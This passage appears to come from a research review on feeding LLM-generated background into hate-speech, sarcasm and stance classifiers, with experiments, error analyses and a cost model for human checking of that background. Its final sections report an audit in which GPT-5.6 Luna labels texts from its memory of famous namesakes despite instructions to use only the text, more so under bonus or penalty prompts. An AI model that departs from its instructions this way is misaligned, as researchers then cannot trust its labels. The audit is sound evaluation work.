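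A model asked to explain why a post might be hateful will usually find a reason. To reduce this label leakage, Brook and Markov did not tell Gemini that they were studying hate speech or that a classifier would use its answer. They asked it for background that would make a tweet easier to understand, including any implicit meaning or sarcasm, explanations of obscure names, and relevant world knowledge. They told it to answer in a short paragraph and "stick to the facts". Wang and colleagues also avoided steering a model towards either label when they had it explain comments.

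Hiding the task only partly works, because asking for implicit meaning invites interpretation. For the tweet "yes kill all christians", Gemini wrote that many definitions of hate speech cover calls for violence against religious groups. For a meme of a woman looking at a car engine, it wrote that the joke relied on a sexist stereotype that women belong in the kitchen. Both answers come close to stating the label. Asking only about names and events would make this less likely, but it would also leave out the interpretation that the classifier needs for the bubble tea comment.

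Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, did the opposite and showed the label to the model writing the background. Their system takes a meme, its label and the group it attacks, searches Wikipedia and writes an explanation that fits. This is possible only for training data, because new memes have no label. They then train a smaller model on the explanations, and the order of training matters. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on MAMI, a collection of memes that annotators had marked as misogynous or not, and on the Hateful Memes Challenge.

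| What the model learned to do | Macro F1, MAMI | Macro F1, Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the background and the label in one answer | 68.6 | 65.2 |
| Give only the label | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| Learn the background first, then the label | 78.1 | 80.2 |

Writing the background and choosing the label in one step was the worst option on both collections. This is probably because the model learned from explanations whose writer knew the answer, but had to write its own without knowing it, and a wrong explanation would have pushed it toward a wrong label. The staged version did better, but it also included an extra round of training on memes the model was unsure about, so the background may not account for all of the improvement.

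### Four ways to combine a post with its background

Once the background exists, it has to reach the classifier somehow. Brook and Markov used SBERT, an embedding model that turns a text into 768 numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers, with the same design as Lin's. They tried four ways of bringing in the background:

- Append & Embed adds the background to the end of the post and turns the combined text into one list of numbers.
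- Embed & Concat turns the post and the background into two separate lists and joins them, so that the network receives 1,536 numbers.
- Context-Embed condenses the background into one vector and places it in front of the post's words inside the embedding model, which then processes everything together.
- LLM Enhance has Gemini rewrite the post so that it includes the background.

They tested these on *Latent Hatred* and the MAMI memes and averaged each score over ten runs. For the memes, the "post" was the words in the image plus a one-sentence description of the picture.

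| Input | Hateful tweets | Type of implicit hate | Misogynous memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Post and Wikipedia text (entity linking) | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Post and ConceptNet | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Append & Embed | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Embed & Concat | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Context-Embed | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| LLM Enhance | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| No classifier: Gemini chooses the label | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

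All the scores are macro F1. Keeping the two texts apart was the best way to use the background in both collections, and rewriting the tweets was worse than adding nothing.

With Embed & Concat, the first 768 numbers are the same as the network would have received without any background, and it can learn from the training examples how much weight to give the other 768. Appending prevents the network from weighting the two separately and can let the background outweigh the post, as in Lin's system, where the average tweet had 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average background had 78. Rewriting also discards the author's wording, which often carries the hostility or sarcasm. A threat with an explanation worked into it reads more like a report of a threat, and the network can't distinguish the author's words from Gemini's. Brook and Markov offer a similar explanation, that separation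 stops the background from interfering with the post's meaning, but they did not test it directly.

Generated background beat knowledge retrieved through entity linking by five points on the tweets, but it beat knowledge retrieved from ConceptNet by only one. That one-point lead is weak evidence that a model's background is better than a database's. The lead over ConceptNet was larger for identifying the type of hate (three points) and on the memes (five).

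Some of the six-point gain on memes, however, may come from extra information about the image, because Gemini had the whole image when it wrote the background, while the classifier without background had only one sentence about the picture. Gemini also did slightly better when it chose the label itself (0.86) than when it wrote background for a classifier (0.85). When a background paragraph explains that a joke is sexist, the classifier's label may simply reflect Gemini's classification.

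Gemini did worse on tweets, especially at classifying the type of hate, where it scored 0.26. The other network was trained on about 5,000 tweets labelled by type, so it could learn how the annotators used categories such as "white grievance", while Gemini was given only the category names.

### Labels that the background broke

Brook and Markov looked for tweets that the classifier labelled correctly without background but wrongly with it. Adding background caused the classifier to miss 158 hateful tweets and flag 187 harmless ones, together 8% of the roughly 4,300 tweets in the test. The background presumably corrected more labels than that, since the overall score rose, but a platform that used it would still make some new mistakes.

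Many of the newly missed tweets were short and openly hostile. The background for "Fight me, communists" included a definition of communism, and the background for "yes kill all christians" included a remark about Christianity's long and complex history. The added text made the input sound descriptive, and the classifier apparently treated it that way, even though the second background paragraph also mentioned hate speech.

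The clearest false alarm is a warning that begins "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Groypers are a white nationalist movement in the United States, and the writer is telling people not to join. Gemini described the movement accurately and even suggested that the tweet was about the consequences of getting involved. The classifier flagged it anyway, probably because the paragraph was full of terms such as "white supremacist" and "anti-Semitic". Nothing in the background was wrong. (Brook and Markov suggest that such errors arise when a prompt asks the model to relate background to hate speech, but their own prompt never mentioned hate speech.)

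The background led the classifier to miss 68 misogynous memes and flag 63 harmless ones. One of the missed memes shows a man and a smiling woman holding mugs, with a caption suggesting that someone who is laughing now will regret the drink. The man is Bill Cosby, and the joke depends on the accusations that he drugged and sexually assaulted women. Gemini identified the couple as Carl and Harriette Winslow from the sitcom *Family Matters* and, with no sign of doubt, explained the meme as a humorous warning against overindulgence. The classifier had labelled the meme misogynous without this explanation but changed its answer with it. Such errors are among the reasons Brook and Markov call for validating generated background.

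Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the dataset's labels. Annotators gave the label "hateful" to a tweet about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin, although the tweet looks like a link to a news story. Brook and Markov found a substantial number of doubtful labels like this one.

Openly hostile posts need no background, so one remedy is to add none. Wang and colleagues sort comments first. Those with an obvious meaning go to a small classifier. Those with clues to a person, place, time or event go to a branch where a language model writes an explanation. The rest, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", go to a third branch that tries to infer the missing situation, because facts would only distract from the sarcasm. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier systems on four datasets. But the sorting step can go wrong. The classifier that sorts the bubble tea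 comment, for example, has to detect that an odd remark about the Atlantic contains a historical clue.

### Supplying only the facts

Gemini's paragraphs mixed facts with interpretation, so Brook and Markov's scores measure only the combined effect of the two. *SEAF* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a system that detects sarcasm in Twitter and Amazon posts containing both text and images. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fills in a form for each post, with separate fields for details such as a description of each image, a literal summary of the text and any visible mismatch between text and images. Another field lists people, brands and cultural references that a general reader may not know, with one sentence of fact about each. The prompt tells the model not to judge whether the post is sarcastic or guess what the author meant. It also bans the words "sarcastic", "ironic"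 and "mocking", along with their synonyms and translations.

One post jokes about a pardon for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and includes pictures of politicians and a bear. To understand it, a reader must know that Joe Biden pardoned his son in December 2024 and that Kennedy had admitted a few months earlier to an incident with a bear in Central Park in 2014. A reader who knows both facts can see that the invented pardon mocks the denial of nepotism. Describing the images would not help, because they don't show the link between the two events.

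To find out which part of the form was useful, Wan and colleagues varied only the text they added to the post.

| Added to the post | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7 |
| Facts about the people and things named | 86.0 |
| The whole form, including those facts | 83.8 |
| The whole form without those facts | 83.5 |
| A summary of the post, as long as the facts | 83.1 |

The facts alone improved results by 2.3 points. Adding the rest of the form made the text about five times as long and removed nearly all of the benefit. Length cannot fully explain this, because a summary as short as the facts gave worse results than adding no text. This is the best evidence so far for asking a model for facts and leaving the interpretation to the classifier, at least when the classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples.

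In a separate test of the complete system, removing the facts lowered macro F1 from 86.2 to 83.7. On an older collection of posts with a single image each, the score fell from 85.4 to 84.2. Removing the text that software had extracted from the images lowered the score by 2.0 points on the first collection and 1.4 on the second.

Wan and colleagues append the facts to the post after a marker, much like the Append & Embed method that came second for Brook and Markov. When they also sent the facts through a second, separate path, macro F1 dropped from 86.0 to 83.9. The apparent conflict between the two results is probably due to differences between the experiments. Brook and Markov used a ready-made embedding model that could not learn what the marker meant, while Wan and colleagues trained theirs on the task. Wan and colleagues' facts were also short, with a median of 37 tokens, and because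 they kept the appended facts when they added the second path, the classifier received the same facts twice, under two extra training objectives. Keeping post and background separate therefore seems most important when the background is long and the encoder is fixed.

The trained classifier also did much better than language models that labelled the posts themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote the facts, scored only 58.0 at detecting sarcasm, and the best of seven models scored 73.0. But those models were given no examples, while the classifier had learned from 7,583 labelled posts.

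There are two reasons to be cautious about the gain. Nobody rated the generated facts for truth, so the scores show only that they were useful on average. The gain also depended on which model wrote the facts. When Wan and colleagues trained and tested the system with text from another model, Qwen3.8-flash, macro F1 was 83.4, slightly below the score without any facts. Yet the same model's text scored 86.1 in a classifier trained on the first model's output. Wan and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is as large as the benefit of the facts.

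### When the background includes reputations

Sarcasm often relies on what people think of someone. Praise for a politician's honesty is more likely to be sarcastic if the politician is widely considered a liar. Zhou and colleagues deliberately include such opinions, as well as plain facts, in the background for RAM-SD, the sarcasm detector that divides the work among several GPT-4o roles. They prompt its "knowledge agent" for the people and events in the text, and for common evaluations, stereotypes and public perceptions of them. They then ask how important this knowledge is for understanding the sarcasm, which tells the agent what the task is and partly presupposes that the text is sarcastic.

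Removing this role lowered the average macro F1 from 77.7 to 75.3, so the mixture of facts and reputations is useful. Zhou and colleagues did not test the facts without the stereotypes, so it is unclear whether they contribute anything. Wan and colleagues' neutral facts produced a gain of about the same size on a different task.

The danger comes in a later step, when another role compares the literal meaning of the post with the background and rates the mismatch from 1 to 10. Suppose the background includes the public's view that a senator is corrupt. A supporter's sincere praise of the senator's integrity would then be a large mismatch, which gives the system a reason to call it sarcastic. The system would be especially likely to misread posts by supporters of unpopular politicians.

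To reduce false alarms, Zhou and colleagues told the agent that looks for rhetorical devices to judge like "a normal linguist, not a sarcasm detector", but they gave the knowledge agent no such instruction.

They also trace how a slant in early material can grow. A sincere tweet about referring to yourself in the plural mentioned another account by its handle. The system retrieved mocking tweets as similar because they were also about Twitter accounts, and the planning role noted "indirect mockery". The later roles found only weak signs, such as "mild irony", but the final judge combined these into a 0.85 probability of sarcasm. No role was assigned to question what the others agreed on. The slant here came from retrieved examples, but the knowledge agent's stereotypes reach the judge in the same way.

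## The case for having people check generated background first

When Gemini mistook Bill Cosby for a sitcom father, its explanation of the meme went straight to the classifier. Anyone who recognized Cosby could have corrected the name in seconds. Supporters of human checking accept that a model may write the background, but they want a person to decide whether each statement is true, relevant and about the right person before it goes to the classifier. Engineers call this kind of process human-in-the-loop.

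The argument has four premises:

1. Models write some false background.
2. False background changes labels.
3. People can detect enough of it to make a difference.
4. Checking the background catches errors that checking only the label would miss.

The first three are empirical and may hold for some collections of posts but not others. Models probably make fewer mistakes about presidents than about town councillors, and a tired checker may approve a false statement because it is fluent and confidently worded.

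Nguyen and Kim, who found that models' labels drifted towards the stance of the background, also tested Wikipedia text that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to favour or oppose the target. When their results are averaged over all 24 combinations of model and dataset, plain text lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, text rewritten to favour the target by 5.4, and text rewritten to oppose it by 8.2. This supports the second premise only indirectly, because the rewritten text was slanted but not necessarily false. The results also suggest a limit to what checking can do, since removing the hostile slant would have recovered less than half of the 8.2 points. The plain text lowered accuracy too, so checkers also have to reject background that is true but unhelpful, which is harder than spotting a wrong name.

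The fourth premise is partly a matter of logic. A reviewer who sees only the meme and the label "not misogynous" cannot know that the classifier's input named the wrong man. A false statement can also lead to the right label by luck. The reviewer then has no label to correct, but the same statement may mislead the classifier on the next post. How often either happens has to be measured.

### Who asks for a check

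Brook and Markov warn that a model's output, unlike a curated database, is "probabilistic and not easily verifiable". It may carry misinformation, stereotypes or defamatory claims into the classifier, and a platform that relies on it could penalize people unfairly. They ask for ways to validate or fact-check generated background and, separately, for human review of high-impact decisions. They don't say that a person has to do the validating, so software might be enough, and the human review could come after the classifier has chosen a label. Nguyen and Kim similarly caution against using retrieved text "without proper curation", partly because someone could edit Wikipedia to change a classifier's output.

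The fullest argument for human checking comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*. They use "implicit knowledge" more broadly than stance or hate speech researchers would, to include reasoning habits and professional know-how that people seldom write down because the effort seems greater than the benefit. Models learn both good and bad habits from their training data, and nobody can check a habit against a source. The paper proposes recording such knowledge in Knowledge Objects, which people can "inspect, verify, and endorse". Each one contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and a record of who has validated it.

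People should be able to understand a Knowledge Object, verify it, trace where it came from, correct it and reuse it. Liu and colleagues stress that understanding something is different from being able to verify it. Gemini's account of the Cosby meme was easy to understand, but it included nothing a reader could use to check whether it was true.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that warns against a certain way of sharing database connections on busy websites. Alice, a senior engineer, compares the warning with reports of 12 past failures and records her approval. When Bob asks the same question, he sees her approval and doesn't have to repeat her work. Six weeks later he finds an exception and adds it to the record. Liu and colleagues call this a change in "verification economics", since one engineer's check can serve 99 others.

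The proposal doesn't transfer perfectly to text classification. Knowledge Objects come from records of people and models working together, so the person who validates one has relevant experience. Someone checking a background statement may know nothing about the politician it describes, but looking up a politician's office is much easier than verifying a habit of reasoning. The paper reports no experiment, and one of the next steps it recommends is testing whether validated entries reduce errors.

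The closest system in use is Community Notes, which shows short explanatory notes under misleading posts on the social network X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes X staff, argues that models should be allowed to write notes but that only people should decide which ones to show. X now accepts notes from AI writers, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) still describes human contributors as the "core and ultimate authority" over what appears. The case for human checking is stronger when the background goes to a classifier, which is less likely than a human reader to ignore a bad note.

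### A checking procedure

Combining these proposals gives a procedure that a research team or platform could follow:

1. Split the background into single claims, so that a true sentence cannot carry a false one along with it.
2. Mark each claim as fact or interpretation. Leave out interpretations of what the author meant, which no source can confirm.
3. Attach a source to each fact. The checker has to open it, because models invent sources too. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 made up 28.6% of its medical references.
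4. Hide the label that the classifier or anyone else has proposed, so that the checker isn't tempted to approve whatever supports it.
5. Have the checker accept, edit or reject the claim, or mark it unknown. An unknown claim stays out of the prompt.
6. Store each approved claim with its source, its scope and a date for the next review.

The table applies the first five steps to Gemini's paragraph about the tweet that said "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers. The decisions are illustrative.

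| Claim | Kind | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "trump" refers to Donald Trump | Fact | Accept |
| His businesses sought H-2B visas for workers at Mar-a-Lago and other properties | Fact | Accept if visa records confirm it |
| H-2B visas cover temporary work outside farming | Fact | Accept, with a link to the government's page |
| His use of them is controversial, given his rhetoric on immigration | Mixed | Edit to say who criticized him and when, or reject |
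| Critics say he should hire Americans instead | Fact about an opinion | Reject as an argument against him |

Critics probably did say this, but in stance detection the last claim would push the classifier towards "against" without making the tweet any clearer.

The stored entry should also state which posts it applies to. For the Univision tweets, the entry might say that the broadcaster dropped Trump's Miss USA pageant in June 2015 and that he sued. It should apply only to posts written before the two sides settled in February 2016, because after that, praise for Univision is weaker evidence of the writer's view of Trump. An entry about a past event like this rarely needs another review, but an entry that names a current minister might need one every month.

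Some evidence suggests that people can give the kind of correction this procedure requires. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which the language model Grok drafts and then revises after contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions from the first three months and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. Revised notes generally earned better ratings. The largest gains followed suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim, although that result comes from only 285 revisions. Collaborative Notes were published less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

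### What checking saves, and what it costs

Suppose a team labels 10,000 posts, and a model writes one background statement for each of 3,000 of them. (All figures here are invented.) If 10% of the statements are false, and each false statement raises the chance of a wrong label by 40 percentage points, the 300 false statements cause 120 extra errors on average. Checkers who catch 80% of the false statements prevent 96 of those errors.

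Checkers also make mistakes. If they reject 5% of the 2,700 true statements, 135 posts lose background that would have helped. If each of these statements would have cut the chance of an error by 0.1, about 13.5 errors return. Checking therefore prevents 82.5 errors overall. The general formula is:

errors prevented = N × [f × d × h − (1 − f) × r × b]

Suppose a share f of N generated statements is false, and checkers catch a share d of the false statements but wrongly reject a share r of the true ones. A false statement raises the chance of an error by h, and a true one lowers it by b. Checking then prevents an expected N × (fdh − (1 − f)rb) errors, which in the example is 3,000 × (0.032 − 0.0045) = 82.5.

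| | Errors caused by false statements | Errors avoided by true statements | Net errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchecked background | 120 | 270 | 150 |
| Checked background | 24 | 256.5 | 232.5 |

Unchecked background still helps in this example, so the example supports checking as an improvement, not as a requirement for using background. The benefit also depends heavily on the checkers' accuracy. If they caught only half of the false statements and rejected 15% of the true ones, they would prevent about 20 errors instead of 82.5.

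Checking 3,000 statements at two minutes each takes 100 hours, or more than an hour per error prevented. But many posts mention the same people and events. If only 400 of the statements are distinct, checking each of those once takes about 13 hours, or roughly ten minutes per error prevented.

An approved entry can still be attached to the wrong post when it is reused. An accurate description of the painter Robert Spencer doesn't help under a tweet about the anti-Islam blogger of the same name. Li and colleagues, who suggest reusing approved notes to spare human raters, raise the same problem and ask whether users should be able to vote against a match separately from the note. Having a person spend ten seconds confirming each of the 3,000 matches would add about eight hours, for a total of 22. Reuse also spreads any mistake the checkers make to more posts. An average entry in the example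 is used for seven or eight posts, and one about a president might be used for hundreds, so a second person should check the most used entries.

A team could save more time by sending people only the doubtful statements. Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with GPT-3 on arithmetic and other reasoning problems. They had the model work through each problem five times and measured how much its answers varied:

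H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of the five attempts that gave answer a. H is 0 when all five agree and rises as they diverge. On one set of word problems, GPT-3's first answer was right 98% of the time when all five attempts agreed and 51% of the time when they didn't. People then corrected the reasoning for only the 40% of problems with the most disagreement, which raised accuracy from 85.0% to 92.5%. The same filter could compare five versions of a background statement. But it would miss any mistake the model makes every time, so nobody would see the error if Gemini always mistook Cosby for the sitcom father.

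### Checkers' politics and the problem of delay

Many of the posts that need background are about politics, and checkers have political views. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed false headlines to 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted a headline removed with probability 0.69 and Republicans with probability 0.34, and the gap remained among people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate.

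Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about the facts. Republicans rated 32% of the pro-Republican headlines accurate, compared with 11% for Democrats. For pro-Democrat headlines, the figures were 21% for Republicans and 25% for Democrats. This supports asking checkers whether a statement is true and hiding the label. Checkers' politics would still matter, since the 21-point gap is substantial and might have been larger if the researchers had not told people the answer.

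A mixed group of checkers should help with the remaining bias. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), small, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated 207 news articles. Their average ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. Using five checkers per entry would raise the total time in the example from 13 hours to 67, which is still less than one person would need to check all 3,000 statements separately.

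Community Notes builds political balance into its scoring. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first two terms represent how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The last term, f_u × f_n, is the agreement expected when the rater and the note share a political outlook. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own score, and X requires a score of at least 0.40, among other conditions, to publish a note. A note that only one side likes gets a low score because f_u × f_n already accounts for most of its support.

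This protection is slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), an analysis of the same system, reports that only 9% of notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post. The formula pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so a note with nine ratings needs average support of about 0.80, after accounting for generosity and politics, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Waiting longer often doesn't help, because 69% of older notes that had good enough ratings but too few of them received no more from qualified users after the third day.

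Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes that X has already published. This rule would improve coverage much more than speed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, it published 35,945 that X had not, but the notes that X had also published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

A researcher labelling last year's tweets can wait a day for a checker, but a platform often can't. The platform could label a new post from the text alone, then run the classifier again once someone has approved the background. It would not need to wait for background on people and events already in its store. Delay is most serious for breaking news, where few entries exist and a model's memory is least reliable.

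### If models keep improving

Better models should write fewer false statements, and at some point checkers would do more harm by rejecting true statements than good by removing false ones. With the other figures in the example unchanged, this happens when fewer than about 1.5% of statements are false. Some current models may already be below that level for presidents and prime ministers. Checkers could sensibly skip entries about these leaders and spend the time on local politicians, recent events and private individuals.

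Results from Community Notes suggest that relevance will remain a problem for longer than writing quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had GPT-5-mini write 1,614 notes from evidence that Grok had found. Raters across the political spectrum preferred these to notes by people. When raters had complaints, they called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones (24% and 23%) but unnecessary more often (37% and 26%). Many of the unnecessary notes corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. Background that treats a joke as a factual claim would be especially harmful to a sarcasm classifier, even if every word were true.

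As models improve, their remaining errors may also become harder to find. Li and colleagues worry that models trained to win approval will learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes and assemble convincing evidence for them. Software can do some of the checking, but Liu and colleagues argue that a model cannot detect mistakes it makes consistently. They add that high-stakes decisions need a person who accepts responsibility, even if the model is always right. That is a good reason to have a person approve the removal of someone's post, but a weaker reason to have one check the background for 10,000 research labels, because each label has little effect on anyone.

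### Checking the label instead

A team could skip the background and have people review the classifier's labels. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 labels would take 83 hours, compared with 22 hours for checking the entries and their matches. But label reviewers can catch errors of every kind, including those on the 7,000 posts that received no background.

But a platform rarely reviews every label. Reviewers mostly look at posts that the classifier flagged or whose authors appealed, so they may never see wrongly cleared posts such as the Cosby meme or the hateful tweets that Brook and Markov's classifier caught without background but missed with it. A reviewer may also have the same knowledge gap as the classifier. Someone who doesn't recognize Cosby will probably agree that the meme is harmless, and showing them Gemini's explanation would make that more likely.

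Correcting the background can also be quicker than redoing the whole task. Cai and colleagues found that up to half of GPT-3's errors came from wrong intermediate steps, and that the final answer was right once people fixed those steps. A correction took about 30 seconds, compared with 60 for solving the problem from the start. A corrected background entry can also improve the labels of later posts about the same person, whereas a corrected label fixes only one post.

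Still, some errors appear only in the label. Gemini's paragraph about groypers was accurate, so a checker would have had little reason to reject it. To see the mistake, someone would have had to compare the label "hateful" with the tweet.

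## The case for labelling only what the text supports

A background statement can be true, relevant and about the right person, and still lead a model to the wrong label. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often newspapers mention the nationality of people accused of crimes. A model reads 5,000 court reports and records the nationality given in each, or "not stated". One report names a famous footballer without mentioning a nationality, and the model answers "Brazilian" because it knows who the player is. The correct label is "not stated", even though the player is Brazilian. Enough such errors would make newspapers seem to mention nationality more often than they do. Because the errors affect only people the model recognizes, the study might also wrongly conclude that papers treat celebrities differently from other defendants.

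Wang and Song build their case on variables like this one, which describe documents and not the people in them. Outside knowledge changes what such a variable measures, even when the knowledge is correct. A label has evidential validity if the text supports it, whether or not it is true of the world. When a model fills a gap in the text from memory, Wang and Song call the result a memory shortcut. Their typology crosses textual support with truth:

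| Does the text support the label? | The label fits the real person | The label doesn't fit the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Valid and true | Valid, but the text is mistaken or is about someone else |
| No | Invalid but true (a memory shortcut) | Invalid and false (an invention) |

Checking labels against an encyclopedia can separate the left column from the right, but not the top row from the bottom, because the rows differ in evidential validity.

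Researchers who study automatic summaries drew the same distinction earlier. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage claims that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that 26.9% of one system's summaries were faithful to the article, while another 7.8% contained unsupported material that was true. In *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung argued that such additions can provide useful background. That is reasonable for a summary, which is meant to inform its reader, but it doesn't help a researcher trying to record what an article contains.

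The damage is greatest when the model is already biased on the question under study. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". They changed only the party's name. Attributing a statement to the far-right Freedom Party made the models 17.2 percentage points more likely to label it negative than when it had no party name. Attributing it to the Greens made them 13.9 points more likely to label it positive. A researcher who used these labels to compare the parties' language would partly be measuring the parties' reputations.

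### An audit with famous names

Wang and Song tested when models take memory shortcuts by putting famous names into short texts whose correct labels they had fixed in advance. They started with the 1,000 most viewed English Wikipedia pages about people and dropped five that were not about individuals. They looked up the occupation, age, country and gender of the remaining 995 people in Wikidata. They also gave each person up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single letter, and an unrelated synthetic name.

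Every name in a group appeared in identical texts. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for instance by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others mentioned only that the person had joined a choir. Wang and Song told the model to use what the text "states or clearly implies" and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". They also varied the instructions and the task, and in October 2026 they sent the resulting 121,594 different prompts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They used 300 of the celebrities to form 30 predictions and tested these on the other 695, where all but one prediction held up.

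No model chose a remembered label when the text contradicted the known facts. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. A text about a plumber in Winnipeg is clearly about someone else with the star's name, so remembered facts about the star don't apply. Cases where the prompt and the model's memory conflict about the same person are harder.

When the text was silent, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory:

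| Label | Increase over synthetic names (percentage points) | Unsupported labels | True of the celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 167 | 163 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 125 | 124 |
| Country | 6.8 | 67 | 67 |

Of the 359 unsupported labels, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous namesake. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. Luna labelled her occupation "entertainment", with the explanation that she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text does not identify her as one.

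Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, so the model was responding to the particular person. The increase for occupation was 30.7 points for people with sustained public attention and 7.3 for those with a single month of fame. It was also high for politicians (23.6 points), which matters for anyone who labels political posts. (All three models often guessed gender from the name, even a synthetic one. Wang and Song left gender out of their main result, since a first name is itself a clue.)

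One could object that a name is part of the text. In a real article, "Sheryl Crow" without further explanation nearly always means the singer, so perhaps the text does "clearly imply" her occupation. The basic prompt never mentioned that the people were fictional namesakes. This objection has some force against Wang and Song's wording, but not against a variable such as "nationality mentioned in the report". Luna's labels are flawed under either reading of the instruction, because a model that follows it for one celebrity in six and ignores it for the rest produces a variable with no clear meaning.

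The texts were also much shorter and tidier than real posts, and each model answered each prompt only once. The 17-point figure shows that a current model can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so with ordinary tweets.

### Instructions that encourage guessing

Adding one sentence to the prompt made Luna's shortcuts more common. An offer of a bonus for every specific label raised the occupation gap from 17.0 to 29.3 points. A warning that experts would check the labels, and that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project, raised it to 25.7. Pressure to work fast raised it only to 20.0.

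If "accurate" means "true of the world", answering from memory is a good strategy, even though the warning sounds like a request for care. Under the warning, 97.6% of the unsupported labels were true. Wang and Song therefore recommend that prompts define accuracy as fidelity to the text and avoid penalizing "cannot determine".

Famous names also affected ratings. The models read notes about job applicants and rated each applicant's suitability for senior leadership from 1 to 10, "based only on the note". When the note described only hobbies, giving the applicant a celebrity's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08, and Luna's by 0.22, from 4.70. The increase for Luna was the one prediction that the second set of figures did not clearly confirm. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5.

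An irrelevant sentence about meeting a celebrity at an airport raised Luna's ratings by 0.19 points for applicants with sparse notes and lowered them by 0.25 points for applicants with detailed notes. These effects are small, but a bias that changes direction depending on how detailed the notes are would be hard to correct for.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Wang and Song tried two remedies. The first was a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and that labels should be based only on the text. The second, name masking, replaced the name with the placeholder PERSON. Each remedy cut Luna's shortcuts to zero, and accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or higher when the text provided those facts.

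When a text gave the person's gender, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy on gender labels from 85.9% to 77.7%, apparently because the model then gave too little weight to clear evidence. Masking raised accuracy to 100% for all three models because pronouns were then the only clue, but it would be useless in a study of what names themselves convey.

A more serious problem is that the reminder can be false outside the experiment. It states that the person in the text is not the celebrity, which was true of Wang and Song's invented characters but would be false for nearly every tweet about Donald Trump. Anyone using it to label political posts would be giving the model false background information in nearly every prompt.

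Masking avoids this but can remove the context that gives a sentence its meaning. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. The layoffs are a sign of trouble at a failing retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology firm. Masking the name and number makes the two announcements look the same. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to predict credit downgrades from company calls held after its training data ended, so that it could not remember the outcomes. Its predictions were worse when the transcripts were masked, and they estimate that nearly 60% of the loss arose because the model interpreted the same passage differently without the names and numbers. This shows that readers use names to interpret sentences as well as to look up facts. It doesn't make name-based labels valid, because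 the model was predicting a future event rather than a property of the text.

Political posts are especially hard to mask. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts by Spain's three main party leaders, masked the leaders and their parties but kept other politicians' names, because removing those would have left little content in many posts, especially those about corruption. Masking also did not always hide the author, since a post written on behalf of the government could only be from Pedro Sánchez.

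A less demanding way to use masking is as a test. Wang and Song labelled each text with and without the name and flagged the items whose two labels differed, which were 12.5% of Luna's and 1.6% of Gemini's. This doubles the number of queries, so they suggest running the test on a sample. A disagreement shows that the name changed the label, and a person can then decide whether it should have.

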